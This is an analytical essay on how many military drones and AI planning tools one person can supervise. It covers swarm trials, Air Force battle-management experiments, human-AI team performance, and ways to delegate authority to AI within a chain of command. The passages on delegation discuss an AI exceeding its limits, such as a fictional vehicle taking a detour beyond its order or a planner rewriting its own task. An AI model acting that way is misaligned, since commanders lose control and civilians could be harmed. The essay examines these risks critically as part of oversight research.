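The largest numbers come from DARPA's Offensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET). Two teams tested swarms of small drones and ground robots at Army training sites built like towns. In the final exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, the swarms had to search a mock town, get past its defences and secure "high-value targets".

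One operator on Northrop Grumman's team ran 174 machines at once, according to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023). The operator drew areas and routes on a map, and software turned them into tasks for individual machines. In one example, nine commands deployed every available machine.

But the operator worked with a commander who watched the mission and usually decided what to do next, an engineer who monitored the machines, and a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff who handled logistics and safety. That makes about 14 machines per person. The team also did mostly reconnaissance, because faults in sensing and positioning often stopped the ground robots from entering buildings.

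The other team, led by Raytheon BBN, designed its system for one operator and up to 250 vehicles. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) reports that the team's actual fleet had 183 vehicles, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 drones. The paper uses simulation to study how to launch so many vehicles from a cramped area, where the limit is space rather than the operator's attention.

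### The swarm commanders' workload

This second team also measured its operators' workload. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude emphatically that one person can. They collected data from two swarm commanders over 12 shifts. On the main days at the mock town, the swarm had roughly 80 to 90 real vehicles and between 30 and 125 simulated ones. Rain moved four of the shifts to a hotel conference room, where all the vehicles were simulated.

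The commander wore a virtual reality headset, loaded a prepared plan, and then ordered tactics such as watching the outside of a building. The software could choose suitable vehicles for each task. Sensors recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and voice, and the noise in the room. Every five seconds, an algorithm combined these into a workload estimate, and a score of 60 or more counted as overload.

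Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were overloads. (Adams and colleagues report 3.2%, apparently because they divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.) The rate varied a good deal. On the day distinguished visitors came, the commander tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible, and 16% of the estimates in the first 35 minutes were overloads. The longest unbroken overload of that shift lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, while the commander tried to work out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

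The estimates have a serious gap because Adams and colleagues did not measure visual workload, which one commander rated as the largest part of the job. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so they used an average from a model of a different task. If the commanders' visual workload was higher than that average, the true overload rate was above the estimated 3.1%. The noise meter also failed for part of every shift.

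Both commanders had helped develop the system and had been on the project for four years. The study is good evidence that an expert can keep about 100 small robots busy with well-designed software and a support crew, but it does not show how many an ordinary captain could handle after a few weeks of training.

### Wingmen and drones in Ukraine

More recent military examples involve far fewer machines per person. The F-22 pilot in the Air Force's October 2026 announcement directed one uncrewed aircraft. A fighter pilot has less attention to spare than a swarm commander in a quiet room. If a pilot spent 30 of her 42 available minutes each hour flying and fighting her own aircraft, the remaining 12 would be enough to review all of one wingman's decisions at the rates used earlier. If she commanded four wingmen, they would have to make at least 75% of their decisions alone.

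After Operation Spiderweb, President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine had used 117 drones with a corresponding number of operators. The drones could partly steer themselves, but Ukraine still assigned about one operator per drone. It chose this ratio for an unusually valuable operation, so the ratio does not show how many drones each operator could have managed. The American flight was a demonstration and does not establish a maximum either.

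### Steering, monitoring and judging the use of force

These numbers differ largely because the operators were doing different tasks. A 2007 review by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, distinguishes between keeping an aircraft in stable flight, navigating it, and managing its mission and sensors. An operator who has to fly an aircraft by hand has little attention left for anything else.

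Steering a machine leaves almost no neglect time, so the fan-out formula gives a span of one machine. At the time of the review, the Predator and Shadow drones each needed a crew of two. Distance makes steering even harder. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot whose papers include both the review and the waiting-time study, told Axios that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could put lives at risk (*What self-driving cars can learn from military drones*, 2026).

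One person can command more machines when the machines fly and navigate themselves. In studies compared by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, one person could handle up to 12 cruise missiles, eight search munitions or about five combat aircraft. The missile operators only had to manage the mission. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that the studies defined control differently and used different levels of automation, so the figures are not directly comparable.

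Deciding whether to use force takes longer than a routine check, and a commander with more machines cannot safely decide any faster. The captain might need 30 seconds every ten minutes to check on a scout, which adds up to three minutes an hour. With 42 minutes available each hour, she could monitor 14 scouts. But suppose a strike decision takes her 15 minutes, because she has to look for civilians, confirm where friendly troops are and consult the brigade commander. If each armed aircraft finds two possible targets an hour, it needs 30 minutes of her time, and she can command only one.

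She actually has six scouts and two armed aircraft. On these figures, the scouts need 18 minutes an hour and the armed aircraft need 60, a total of 78, which is nearly twice the time she has. Eight aircraft are too many for the work she has to do, even though the number is well below the span of 14. After checking the scouts, she has 24 minutes left, enough for one strike decision an hour. Her headquarters should therefore limit the number of strike decisions it sends her, as well as the number of aircraft.

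The OFFSET trials provide almost no evidence about this kind of judgement. The teams placed printed tags around the town to stand for enemies, civilians and explosives, and each machine identified them by reading the code, so nobody had to decide from a blurred image whether a man was carrying a rifle or a shovel. It would be a mistake to apply the number of machines one person commanded in those trials to armed drones over a real town.

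In an experiment described in the 2007 review, Dunlap and colleagues gave operators four, six or eight simulated combat aircraft, whose plans took effect only if the operator approved them. Operators got used to accepting the proposals, which were usually right, and under higher automation the aircraft attacked more things that were not targets. The final design limited each operator to four aircraft. Counting approvals would not have revealed that operators had too many aircraft, because a person formally approved every plan.

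### Commanding groups

The OFFSET commanders managed such large numbers mainly by giving orders to groups. According to Oregon State University, they selected plays and made small adjustments instead of driving individual vehicles. If the captain orders "search the northern valley", her interaction time is about the same whether the order goes to two scouts or 20. Fan-out then limits how many groups she can command. With six groups of 15, she would command 90 aircraft while keeping track of six groups.

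Commanding vehicles as a group reduces the commander's workload only while the group can solve its own problems. At Fort Campbell, launching many vehicles together caused jams. The vehicles usually cleared these themselves, but on the visitors' day the commander intervened early to get them moving, and the commander's estimated workload rose. Picking particular vehicles for a task also took more effort than letting the software choose. A captain with 90 aircraft might spend most of her time on the few that were stuck.

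Group orders also spread mistakes. If she draws the wrong boundary for a group of 15 scouts, all 15 search the wrong valley. Group orders do not reduce the work of judging whether to use force, either. If the scouts find ten possible launchers, she still has to assess who is near each one. She could approve "all launchers in the valley" in one order, but then she would be relying on the software to decide what counts as a launcher.

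### Extra supervisors, human and AI

The simplest way to command more machines is to add people. Two officers who each take three aircraft can fully review six. If they share a single queue, they can review seven, with each still busy 70% of the time. The average wait would be about 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for one officer alone with the same workload, because neither sits idle while decisions pile up for the other.

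The drawback is that both officers must follow all seven aircraft. If catching up adds one minute to each review, they can manage only four aircraft together, fewer than if they had divided the aircraft between them. Dividing the work by type may be better, with one officer watching the searches and the other judging strikes. Northrop Grumman's team did something similar, with one person deciding what the swarm should do and another operating the controls.

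An AI agent could also supervise the machines and answer to a human operator. Barnes and colleagues describe RoboLeader, a series of US Army experiments that tested this arrangement with simulated vehicles. In the convoy version, the operator supervised a ground robot, a drone and a crewed vehicle while watching for threats around their own vehicle, and the agent suggested new routes when something unexpected happened. Results varied with people's gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling their attention, so the same number of machines may not suit every officer. Barnes and colleagues suggest that layers of such agents could let one person oversee much larger networks.

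Adding a layer reduces the number of subordinates who report to the captain, but not the number of decisions. In the earlier example with 35 aircraft, 189 decisions an hour went unreviewed. Suppose an AI supervisor checks these, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 5% of the correct decisions. The captain spends two minutes on each flag, so she can command only 23 aircraft instead of 35. Unseen errors fall from 1.9 an hour to 0.25, slightly fewer than she had with eight aircraft and no AI supervisor.

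That would be an excellent trade, but only if the supervisor notices what the aircraft missed. If it uses the same image software, it may catch only 20% of their errors. The captain would still command 23 aircraft and handle about as many false alarms, but nearly one error an hour would go unseen. Before relying on one to let an officer command more aircraft, an army should measure how often the supervisor catches the mistakes the aircraft actually make, especially in conditions such as fog, where many aircraft fail together.

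## What trials and operations show about performance

Since April 2025 the US Air Force has tested AI planning tools in Las Vegas in a series of two-week experiments called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Battle managers direct aircraft and weapons during an operation. Software teams write tools for part of that job, and battle managers try them in a simulated war. Evidence from real operations is more limited and comes mostly from outside monitors who count casualties and from commanders who describe their successes.

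### The DASH and MASH experiments

| Trial | Task | Who took part | Main published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions to consider against a target or other unit | US and Canadian staff, five software teams | Decisions seven times faster with AI |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Match weapons to targets | US staff, seven software teams | 30 times as many options |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write courses of action | US, Canadian and British staff, seven software teams | Best tool's plans 97% viable, human plans 48% |
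| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force staff, seven software teams | No overall figures |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and write courses of action | US Air Force and Space Force staff, military and company software teams | No performance figures |

In DASH 1, the staff worked through one scenario with their usual tools and then a similar one with AI. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) quotes the project's leader as saying that the average decision took a seventh of the time with AI. The software also responded to more than twice as many problems as the humans had alone, and made errors about as often as they did. Only the speed result describes people working with AI, because the other two measure the software's own output. Everyone did the AI round second, so practice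 may explain some of the gain in speed.

Estimates of the speed gained from AI in the DASH 2 wargame differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the project, puts the gain at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software wrote ten plans in about eight seconds, while people took 16 minutes to write three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) used Claude's figures to calculate a 400-fold gain per plan.

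Claude's eight seconds do not include the time someone needs to read the plans. If a battle manager takes two minutes to check each one, ten plans take 20 minutes, which is longer than the human team took to write its three. The tools ranked their suggestions, so she might check only the top two or three, and with the most productive tools she would have little choice. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of them each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. One company's tool was right about 70% of the time, and at that rate 90 of 300 options would be bad.

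### Testing the DASH 3 figures

The strongest claims come from DASH 3. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that the AI tools produced plans in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes. Evaluators judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the human plans. The article also gives a time saving of "up to 90%", but doesn't explain why this is lower than the roughly 95% saved by going from 19 minutes to one.

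The 97% is the score of the best of several tools, while the 48% describes typical human work. The Air Force has not published an average for the tools or a score for the best human team. Picking the best tool after the test also favours whichever one was lucky. Suppose seven equally good tools each wrote 20 plans, and each plan had an 80% chance of being viable. The top score would average about 91% by chance. With 200 plans per tool, it would average about 84%.

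However, luck is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If all seven tools were no better than the participants, at 48%, the best of them would be expected to score only about 63% over 20 plans. The winning tool was therefore probably better than the participants at these problems. Nobody can say by how much without knowing the number of plans and participants, which the official account omits. It also omits whether the evaluators knew which plans came from software.

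The conditions put the human planners at a disadvantage, and Ohlund acknowledged many of these caveats himself in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose unfamiliar problems, such as protecting a disabled Navy vessel, and put the staff under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, and people often forgot or misremembered the contents. The trial is good evidence that software can plan well from a new briefing, but weaker evidence that it plans better than an experienced staff doing familiar work.

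The winning tool also had help from its developers, who had converted every spreadsheet and written document in the briefing into a form it could use. In a war, someone would have to repeat this work whenever the data changed, and the published planning time does not seem to include it.

Writing courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force counts in developing a plan that a force can carry out. If software did each step correctly 97% of the time and nobody caught its mistakes, 67% of plans would be free of error (0.97^13). According to Ohlund, none of the tools was ready for operational use.

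MASH began to test several steps together. Software from the Air Force's research laboratory connected tools from three teams, so that the output of one became the input of the next. Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task the week before. With the tool, the team completed five or six. The improvement is large, but the team had also had a week's practice. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way and described only "initial trends" towards faster decisions and more options.

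In the July 2026 trial, a Space Force member led the crew, and the organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Software compared runs with and without the companies' tools and immediately showed the teams the results. Henley does not report the results in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*.

### People with AI against AI alone

The published DASH results don't compare all three of people alone, AI alone and people with AI on the same problems. DASH 2 compared human-only teams with human-machine teams, and the main DASH 3 figures compare software with people. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a battle manager improves the best tool's plans or makes them worse.

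A reviewer could easily make a set of plans worse. Suppose she reviews 100 plans, 97 of them viable, and replaces each one she rejects with her own, which has a 48% chance of being viable. If she catches all three bad plans but also rejects three good ones, she can expect 96.9 viable plans, slightly fewer than the 97 she would have had by approving everything.

She would do better to send rejected plans back to the software. If each new plan also has a 97% chance of being viable, she improves the result as long as she rejects bad plans at a higher rate than good ones. This assumes that the software does not repeat its mistake and that all bad plans are equally harmful. A reviewer who slightly lowers the share of viable plans may still be worth having if she stops a plan that would kill friendly troops.

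### Mistakes and hallucinations

Reports on the series seem to disagree about whether the AI tools hallucinated, or made things up. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* used the term to describe DASH 2. After DASH 3, Ohlund said his team had not observed any hallucinations.

Claude's example from DASH 2 was an omission. The software might propose a real infrared-guided weapon for a real target but fail to account for cloud that could stop the weapon from detecting it. Such errors are consistent with the official finding that the software was about as accurate as people, since people also forget things.

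Ohlund's statement about DASH 3 depends on what counts as a hallucination. Henley's article defines the term as "incorrect or irrelevant outputs", which presumably includes the 3% of the best tool's plans that were not viable. Ohlund probably meant something narrower, such as an invented aircraft. The simulation also could not fully model weather, so people entered effects such as airfield closures by hand. DASH 3 was therefore a poor test of whether developers had fixed the problem with clouds.

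The public accounts document omissions but contain no clear example of an invented fact, perhaps because the developers worked from a fixed set of documents. Omissions are harder to spot because everything in the plan exists. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Major General Luke Cropsey recommends keeping AI to narrow uses at first, so that people still have a good sense of what the answer should look like. But much of the tools' appeal is that they suggest options battle managers would not have considered. One sergeant in DASH 2 said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he would also struggle to notice what was missing from a plan that relied on them.

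### When a pair beats the better partner

Civilian researchers have often compared the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever did better (*g* = −0.23). If the better partner averaged 70 points with a standard deviation of 10, a *g* of −0.23 would mean the pair averaged 67.7.

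The result depended heavily on which partner was stronger. When people were better than the AI, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments shows both patterns:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

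Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If the DASH 3 figures are roughly right, battle managers facing unfamiliar problems are more like the people judging hotel reviews.

The 2024 analysis mostly covered AI that predates today's language models. Its successor, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. It draws on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better partner alone (*g* = −0.35).

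AI agents found the papers and extracted the data for this analysis, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage. The comparison with the better partner uses 54 experiments, and leaving out the outliers reduced the loss to −0.20. The comparison is also slightly biased against the pairs, mainly when the two partners' scores are close, because choosing the better score afterwards favours the one helped by luck, as with the best tool in DASH 3. Pairs probably do perform worse than the better partner on average, but results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular headquarters.

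Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is useful new evidence because the 2024 analysis had found only three experiments that assigned parts in advance. However, those experiments may also have differed in other ways. A headquarters could try this division by having software work out routes and fuel while an officer decides how much risk to accept, instead of asking both to choose a plan.

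### Errors caught and good advice rejected

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) sets out what a person and an AI must do together to outperform either one alone. For each case, it compares the person's own answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. If the pair always keeps an answer that both gave, whether it outperforms them depends entirely on what happens when they disagree.

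Suppose an officer and an AI system each judge whether 100 vehicles are rocket launchers. Both are right about 60 and both are wrong about ten. The AI alone is right about another 20, and the officer alone is right about the last ten. The AI would therefore score 80 by itself and the officer 70. They might settle their 30 disagreements like this:

| Officer's own answer | AI's answer | Final decision | Cases | What happened |
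|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | 7 | She caught an AI error |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 3 | She gave up a correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | She accepted good advice |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 5 | She rejected good advice |

Together they score 82 (60 + 7 + 15). This is higher than the AI's score because she caught seven of its errors and rejected only five pieces of good advice. The pair also beat her own score, since she accepted good advice 15 times and gave up a correct answer only three times. If she had rejected eight pieces of good advice, the pair would have scored 79, which is lower than the AI's score alone.

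Campagner and colleagues applied their framework to seven clinical case studies and described a "dominance trap", in which people paired with a much stronger AI system correct fewer of its errors. A human-AI pair can still outperform either partner alone despite some automation bias, provided the two tend to make mistakes in different cases. People can also lose the benefit of AI by rejecting its advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight.

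The published DASH results include none of the four counts in the table. To collect them, the Air Force would have to record a battle manager's own answer before showing her the software's. That could change her behaviour, because people may defend an answer once they have committed to it. It would therefore be sensible to do this for only a random sample of problems. The Air Force collected data on performance, workload and teamwork in DASH 2, and may already have some of the data it needs for these counts.

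### Early AI targeting in Somalia

Combat records include real consequences, which simulations cannot, but they rarely include a fair comparison. According to the journalist Katrina Manson, Project Maven's image software arrived at a base used by US special forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, looks at what happened to civilian harm afterwards. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

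| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths rose mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. Higher deaths per strike account for the other 19, though this part is less certain. Civilians were reportedly harmed in about nine strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after it, and the difference in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could easily be due to chance.

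Other changes could explain both parts of the increase. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The US then loosened its rules for strikes, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. Trump's administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Some of these changes happened before December 2017, so the "before" period probably includes strikes under the looser rules, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

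Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that much of its information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, and that it has become harder to tell who carried out a strike. If local reporting improved over the four years, some of the increase in the counts may reflect better records. Official figures are no substitute for these counts, since The Intercept reported in February 2020 that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in Somalia from more than a decade of operations.

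The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so the Airwars data cannot show that Maven caused more deaths. In the Intercept version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), Shabibi makes the more defensible claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, a fair challenge to people who say it did. The Pentagon could test Maven's effect by comparing strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules.

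Any such study would have to measure more than detection. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm labourer named Barakat told NPR that he had been on his way home with two friends. Both died, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, Maven would have passed a test of vehicle detection even though the decision to attack was wrong.

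### Benefits reported from the war with Iran

Commanders have also credited AI with saving American lives and equipment. On 12 May 2026 Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee that an AI tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" over 60 days of the war with Iran. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) reports that the tool converts Top Secret intelligence to the lower Secret classification and sends it to aircrews and drone operators within two or three seconds. This used to take people 20 to 30 minutes, and they now supervise the process instead of handling every step.

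Faster warnings could help because a drone flying at 200 miles per hour covers 67 to 100 miles in 20 to 30 minutes, so it could fly past a missile battery before a slow warning arrived. But Conley did not say how many aircraft the tool had saved, and the data he mentioned is not public.

To support his claim, the Air Force would have to count the warnings that led crews to avoid a real threat and estimate how many of those aircraft Iran would otherwise have hit. It should also count missed threats, false warnings, and any secrets the tool passed on by mistake. Iranian fire had brought down an F-15E and an A-10 by the time of the hearing, but losses alone can't confirm or refute his claim because nobody knows how many aircraft the US would have lost without the tool.

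Mistakes also do less harm in this job than in targeting. A false warning usually makes an aircraft take a detour, while a wrong entry on a target list can kill civilians, as it did at the school in Minab on the first day of the same war. Even if Conley's data supports his claim, it would not show that AI helps as much in choosing what to strike.

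## Delegating authority to AI within the chain of command

At 04:15 the captain has more decisions than she can review. Which ones she may hand over to her AI planner depends on the authority she holds, what her orders let her pass on, and what law and national policy allow, however well the planner did in trials. Officers delegate to people every day, often in a sentence or two, because a sergeant can fill in the missing details, but a machine needs many more of those details in writing.

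### What a delegation must specify

A delegation to a machine should specify at least the task, the area, how long the authority lasts, what effects the machine may cause, when it must consult a human, who can recall the authority, and whether the machine may pass any of it on. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons already requires some of this. Under the directive, a weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator.

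Hepworth and colleagues use a fictional example to show how easily such an order can leave a gap. An uncrewed ground vehicle has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery during a battle. The commander picks a route partly under trees, puts concealment ahead of speed, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5% to the travel time. Dust slows the vehicle, adding 2% to 3%, and it only reports the delay. Then a fallen tree requires a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour, and the commander approves afterwards.

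Hepworth and colleagues treat the detour as good initiative. But the order specified when to notify the commander but not what to do if the message failed, and the vehicle's guess succeeded because the story was written that way. An armed aircraft that applied the same reasoning might fire near the village because the mission's purpose is to protect the bridge. A delegation therefore needs to distinguish limits that a machine may exceed when it can't reach the commander from those it may never exceed.

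It should also state whether a limit applies to each action or to the whole mission. If the 5% limit applied to each detour separately, four detours of 4% would make the journey 17% longer (1.04^4) without the vehicle having to notify anyone.

Hepworth and colleagues expect a machine to split its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. A machine should not pass on more authority than it has, and it should pass on every limit along with the task. Limits on how many machines may do something at once need extra care, because each machine can follow its instructions while the group breaks the limit. For example, if at most two scouts may fly over the eastern road at once, and the planner tells three scouts to go there whenever they see traffic, all three can end up there together.

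Some people have proposed that machines should direct humans too. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) mentions a British officer who suggested promoting a robot to corporal and putting people under its command. Hepworth and colleagues cite a study by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where humans directed machines than in teams where machines directed humans.

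### An order for the river crossing

The captain could give her planner this order at 04:15:

| Element | The captain's order |
|---|---|
| Task | Find and track launchers that could hit the bridge |
| Area | The hills on the far bank, up to 40 kilometres from the bridge |
| Time | From 04:15 to 05:00, when the authority lapses |
| Permitted effects | Move the six scouts; give no orders to the armed aircraft |
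| When to ask | Before sending a scout within range of a known radar |
| Recall | The captain or the brigade commander, by radio, at any time |
| Passing it on | The planner may give scouts search tasks, but scouts may not change them |

She could not have included permission to release weapons, even if she trusted the planner completely, because the brigade commander controls the weapons settings and an officer can't delegate authority she does not have.

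At 04:25 the enemy jams the links to two of the scouts. The planner runs in the command post, so it loses contact with them and cannot use its new authority over them. The order also forbids the scouts to change their own tasks. They need a separate delegation, loaded before take-off, that lets them search a set area by themselves after losing the link.

Jamming also blocks recall by radio, so only the time limit is certain to work. A shorter limit is safer, but if the captain had to renew the scouts' authority every ten minutes, 20 minutes of jamming would leave them without it for at least ten minutes. An expiry time of 05:00 is reasonable for searching. If the brigade commander allowed the armed aircraft to carry out strikes that the captain had already approved, a five-minute limit would be better for those strikes, because a launcher has only a 3% chance of moving in that time at the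 rate assumed earlier.

At 04:31 the captain orders a scout to stay over the quarry. A minute later the planner receives a conflicting order from the brigade commander to send every scout to the eastern road. He sent it at 04:12, before he and the captain agreed to watch the quarry, but jamming delayed it. A planner that went by rank or by time of arrival would follow this older order, because the brigade commander outranks the captain and his order arrived last.

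The planner should compare when the orders were issued. If it can't tell which is current, it should leave the scouts where they are and show the captain both orders. Weapons need a stricter rule, in which any genuine order to hold fire overrides an order to fire, whoever sent it. An enemy could then stop the aircraft from firing by forging a hold order, so the software has to authenticate orders.

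Finally, the situation changes at 04:40, when the river rises and the brigade moves its crossing six kilometres upstream. The planner could follow its order exactly and still protect a bridge that nobody will use. A sergeant who knew that the purpose was to get the brigade across would move the search, and a planner with the commander's intent in its instructions might propose the same. But allowing the planner to move the search without asking would let it rewrite its own task.

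A better order would list the assumptions behind it, such as the crossing site, and require the planner to ask as soon as one of them fails. News that the site has changed won't reach a jammed scout, so the order must again rely on the time limit. With these additions the order would be too long to write at 04:15, and the captain would have to prepare it before the mission. Hepworth and colleagues describe a similar idea by Devitt, who proposed written directives for autonomous weapons, modelled on the ones patients use to state in advance which treatments they would accept.

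### Which principles of mission command a machine can meet

Hepworth and colleagues are more optimistic than Bunker was in 2020. They change his "yes and no" to "yes" for shared understanding, commander's intent, orders and initiative, though they qualify their answers on understanding and initiative. But they base this partly on their fictional ground vehicle, which illustrates how a machine would meet a principle but is not evidence that any existing machine does.

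In both assessments, the answer for mutual trust is "no" because the machine can't trust its commander. The commander may also trust the machine for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine a supply vehicle that always follows the platoon sergeant because of a quirk in how its software weighs familiar data. Soldiers could easily mistake this for loyalty and rely on the vehicle more than its record justifies.

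**Shared understanding.** A machine can hold a working model of the mission and its limits, and Hepworth and colleagues consider that enough for a "yes". They admit that researchers measure shared understanding only in humans, usually with questionnaires, and have not defined it for machines, which makes the "yes" hard to check. One way to test the captain's planner would be to give it and an experienced officer the same twenty changes to the plan, such as a new crossing site, and compare the consequences each identifies.

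Machines still seem only partly able to work from a statement of intent. They can use one to choose between plans, as COA-GPT did, but intent matters most for what it implies, and the models tested by Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues were weakest at inference.

Hepworth and colleagues call a machine's initiative "functionally bounded", meaning it solves problems by itself within limits. But in mission command, initiative matters most when the orders no longer fit the situation, and a subordinate may then have to go beyond them, as the ground vehicle did. A commander can reasonably allow this for searching and movement, where most mistakes are reversible, but shouldn't allow it for weapons.

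**Acceptance of risk.** Both assessments give "yes" because machines are good at calculating risk, but accepting a risk is a separate decision. The planner can estimate that a flight has a 30% chance of losing a scout, but a person has to decide how many scouts a launcher is worth. The captain might accept an expected loss of one scout by 05:00 and let the planner manage the risk within that limit, which two flights at 30% and one at 40% would use up.

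### Control, command and subordinate agents

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known standard for human authority over autonomous weapons. Hepworth and colleagues take four common elements from earlier reviews of it. Operators need enough training and information to make informed decisions, and they need the means and time to intervene. The weapon must behave predictably and reliably, and a system of accountability must cover it from design to retirement.

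The best argument against the standard is that it fails when people most need the machine to act alone. If control requires a working link, the enemy can cut it off by jamming, and a fast missile can leave too little time for any control that requires thought. Hepworth and colleagues add that a constant link gives the enemy something to attack.

However, this argument depends on Hepworth and colleagues' narrow definition of meaningful human control as direct oversight with the ability to intervene. If control also includes limits that a person sets in advance, the captain's order for the river crossing is still a form of control during jamming.

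Hepworth and colleagues propose an alternative, "meaningful human command", in which a commander gives the machine a mission and lets it choose the method, within the commander's intent. This suits aircraft with jammed communications much better and uses habits that officers already have. The main objection is that mission command works among people because subordinates share years of training, professional norms and a sense of when an order has become absurd, which allows commanders to be vague. Hepworth and colleagues want designers to build similar constraints into machines, but they leave open how anyone would verify them. Until someone can, it is safer to use the commander's intent to further restrict what a machine may do than to justify exceeding its limits.

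Nichols goes further and wants the Pentagon to stop treating AI agents as tools and organise them in units under human commanders, who would hold all the authority and bear all the risk. Each unit would qualify its agents on real missions and control its own models. Nichols has some related experience, since he runs dozens of agents in his basement on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. They try to buy underpriced AI hardware before scalpers do, and they keep working within his intent when he can't be reached.

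The worst an agent can do in that job is waste his money, so the basement example is weak evidence about military use. The task results published by the evaluator METR, which Nichols himself cites, are grounds for a more serious objection. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts, yet failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Success at a hard task is good evidence that a soldier can do an easier one, but not that these agents can, so a commander can't infer much from an agent's qualification.

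Nichols proposes qualifying agents task by task, which is right but requires a lot of testing. Six successes in six trials are weak evidence, because an agent that fails 39% of the time would still pass all six about one time in 20. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 5% of the time, a unit would need to see 59 successes in a row on each task, and again after every major update.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

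The main American policy, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not ban autonomous weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from that review, as are some supervised systems that defend bases and ships. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

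The definitions determine which weapons get this scrutiny. A weapon counts as only semi-autonomous if an operator has selected the target or a specific group of targets, but the group can be large. The captain has clearly made the choice if she selects "the three launchers at the quarry", but the software does much of the selecting if she selects "all launchers in the valley". The directive gives no number of targets that separates the two cases.

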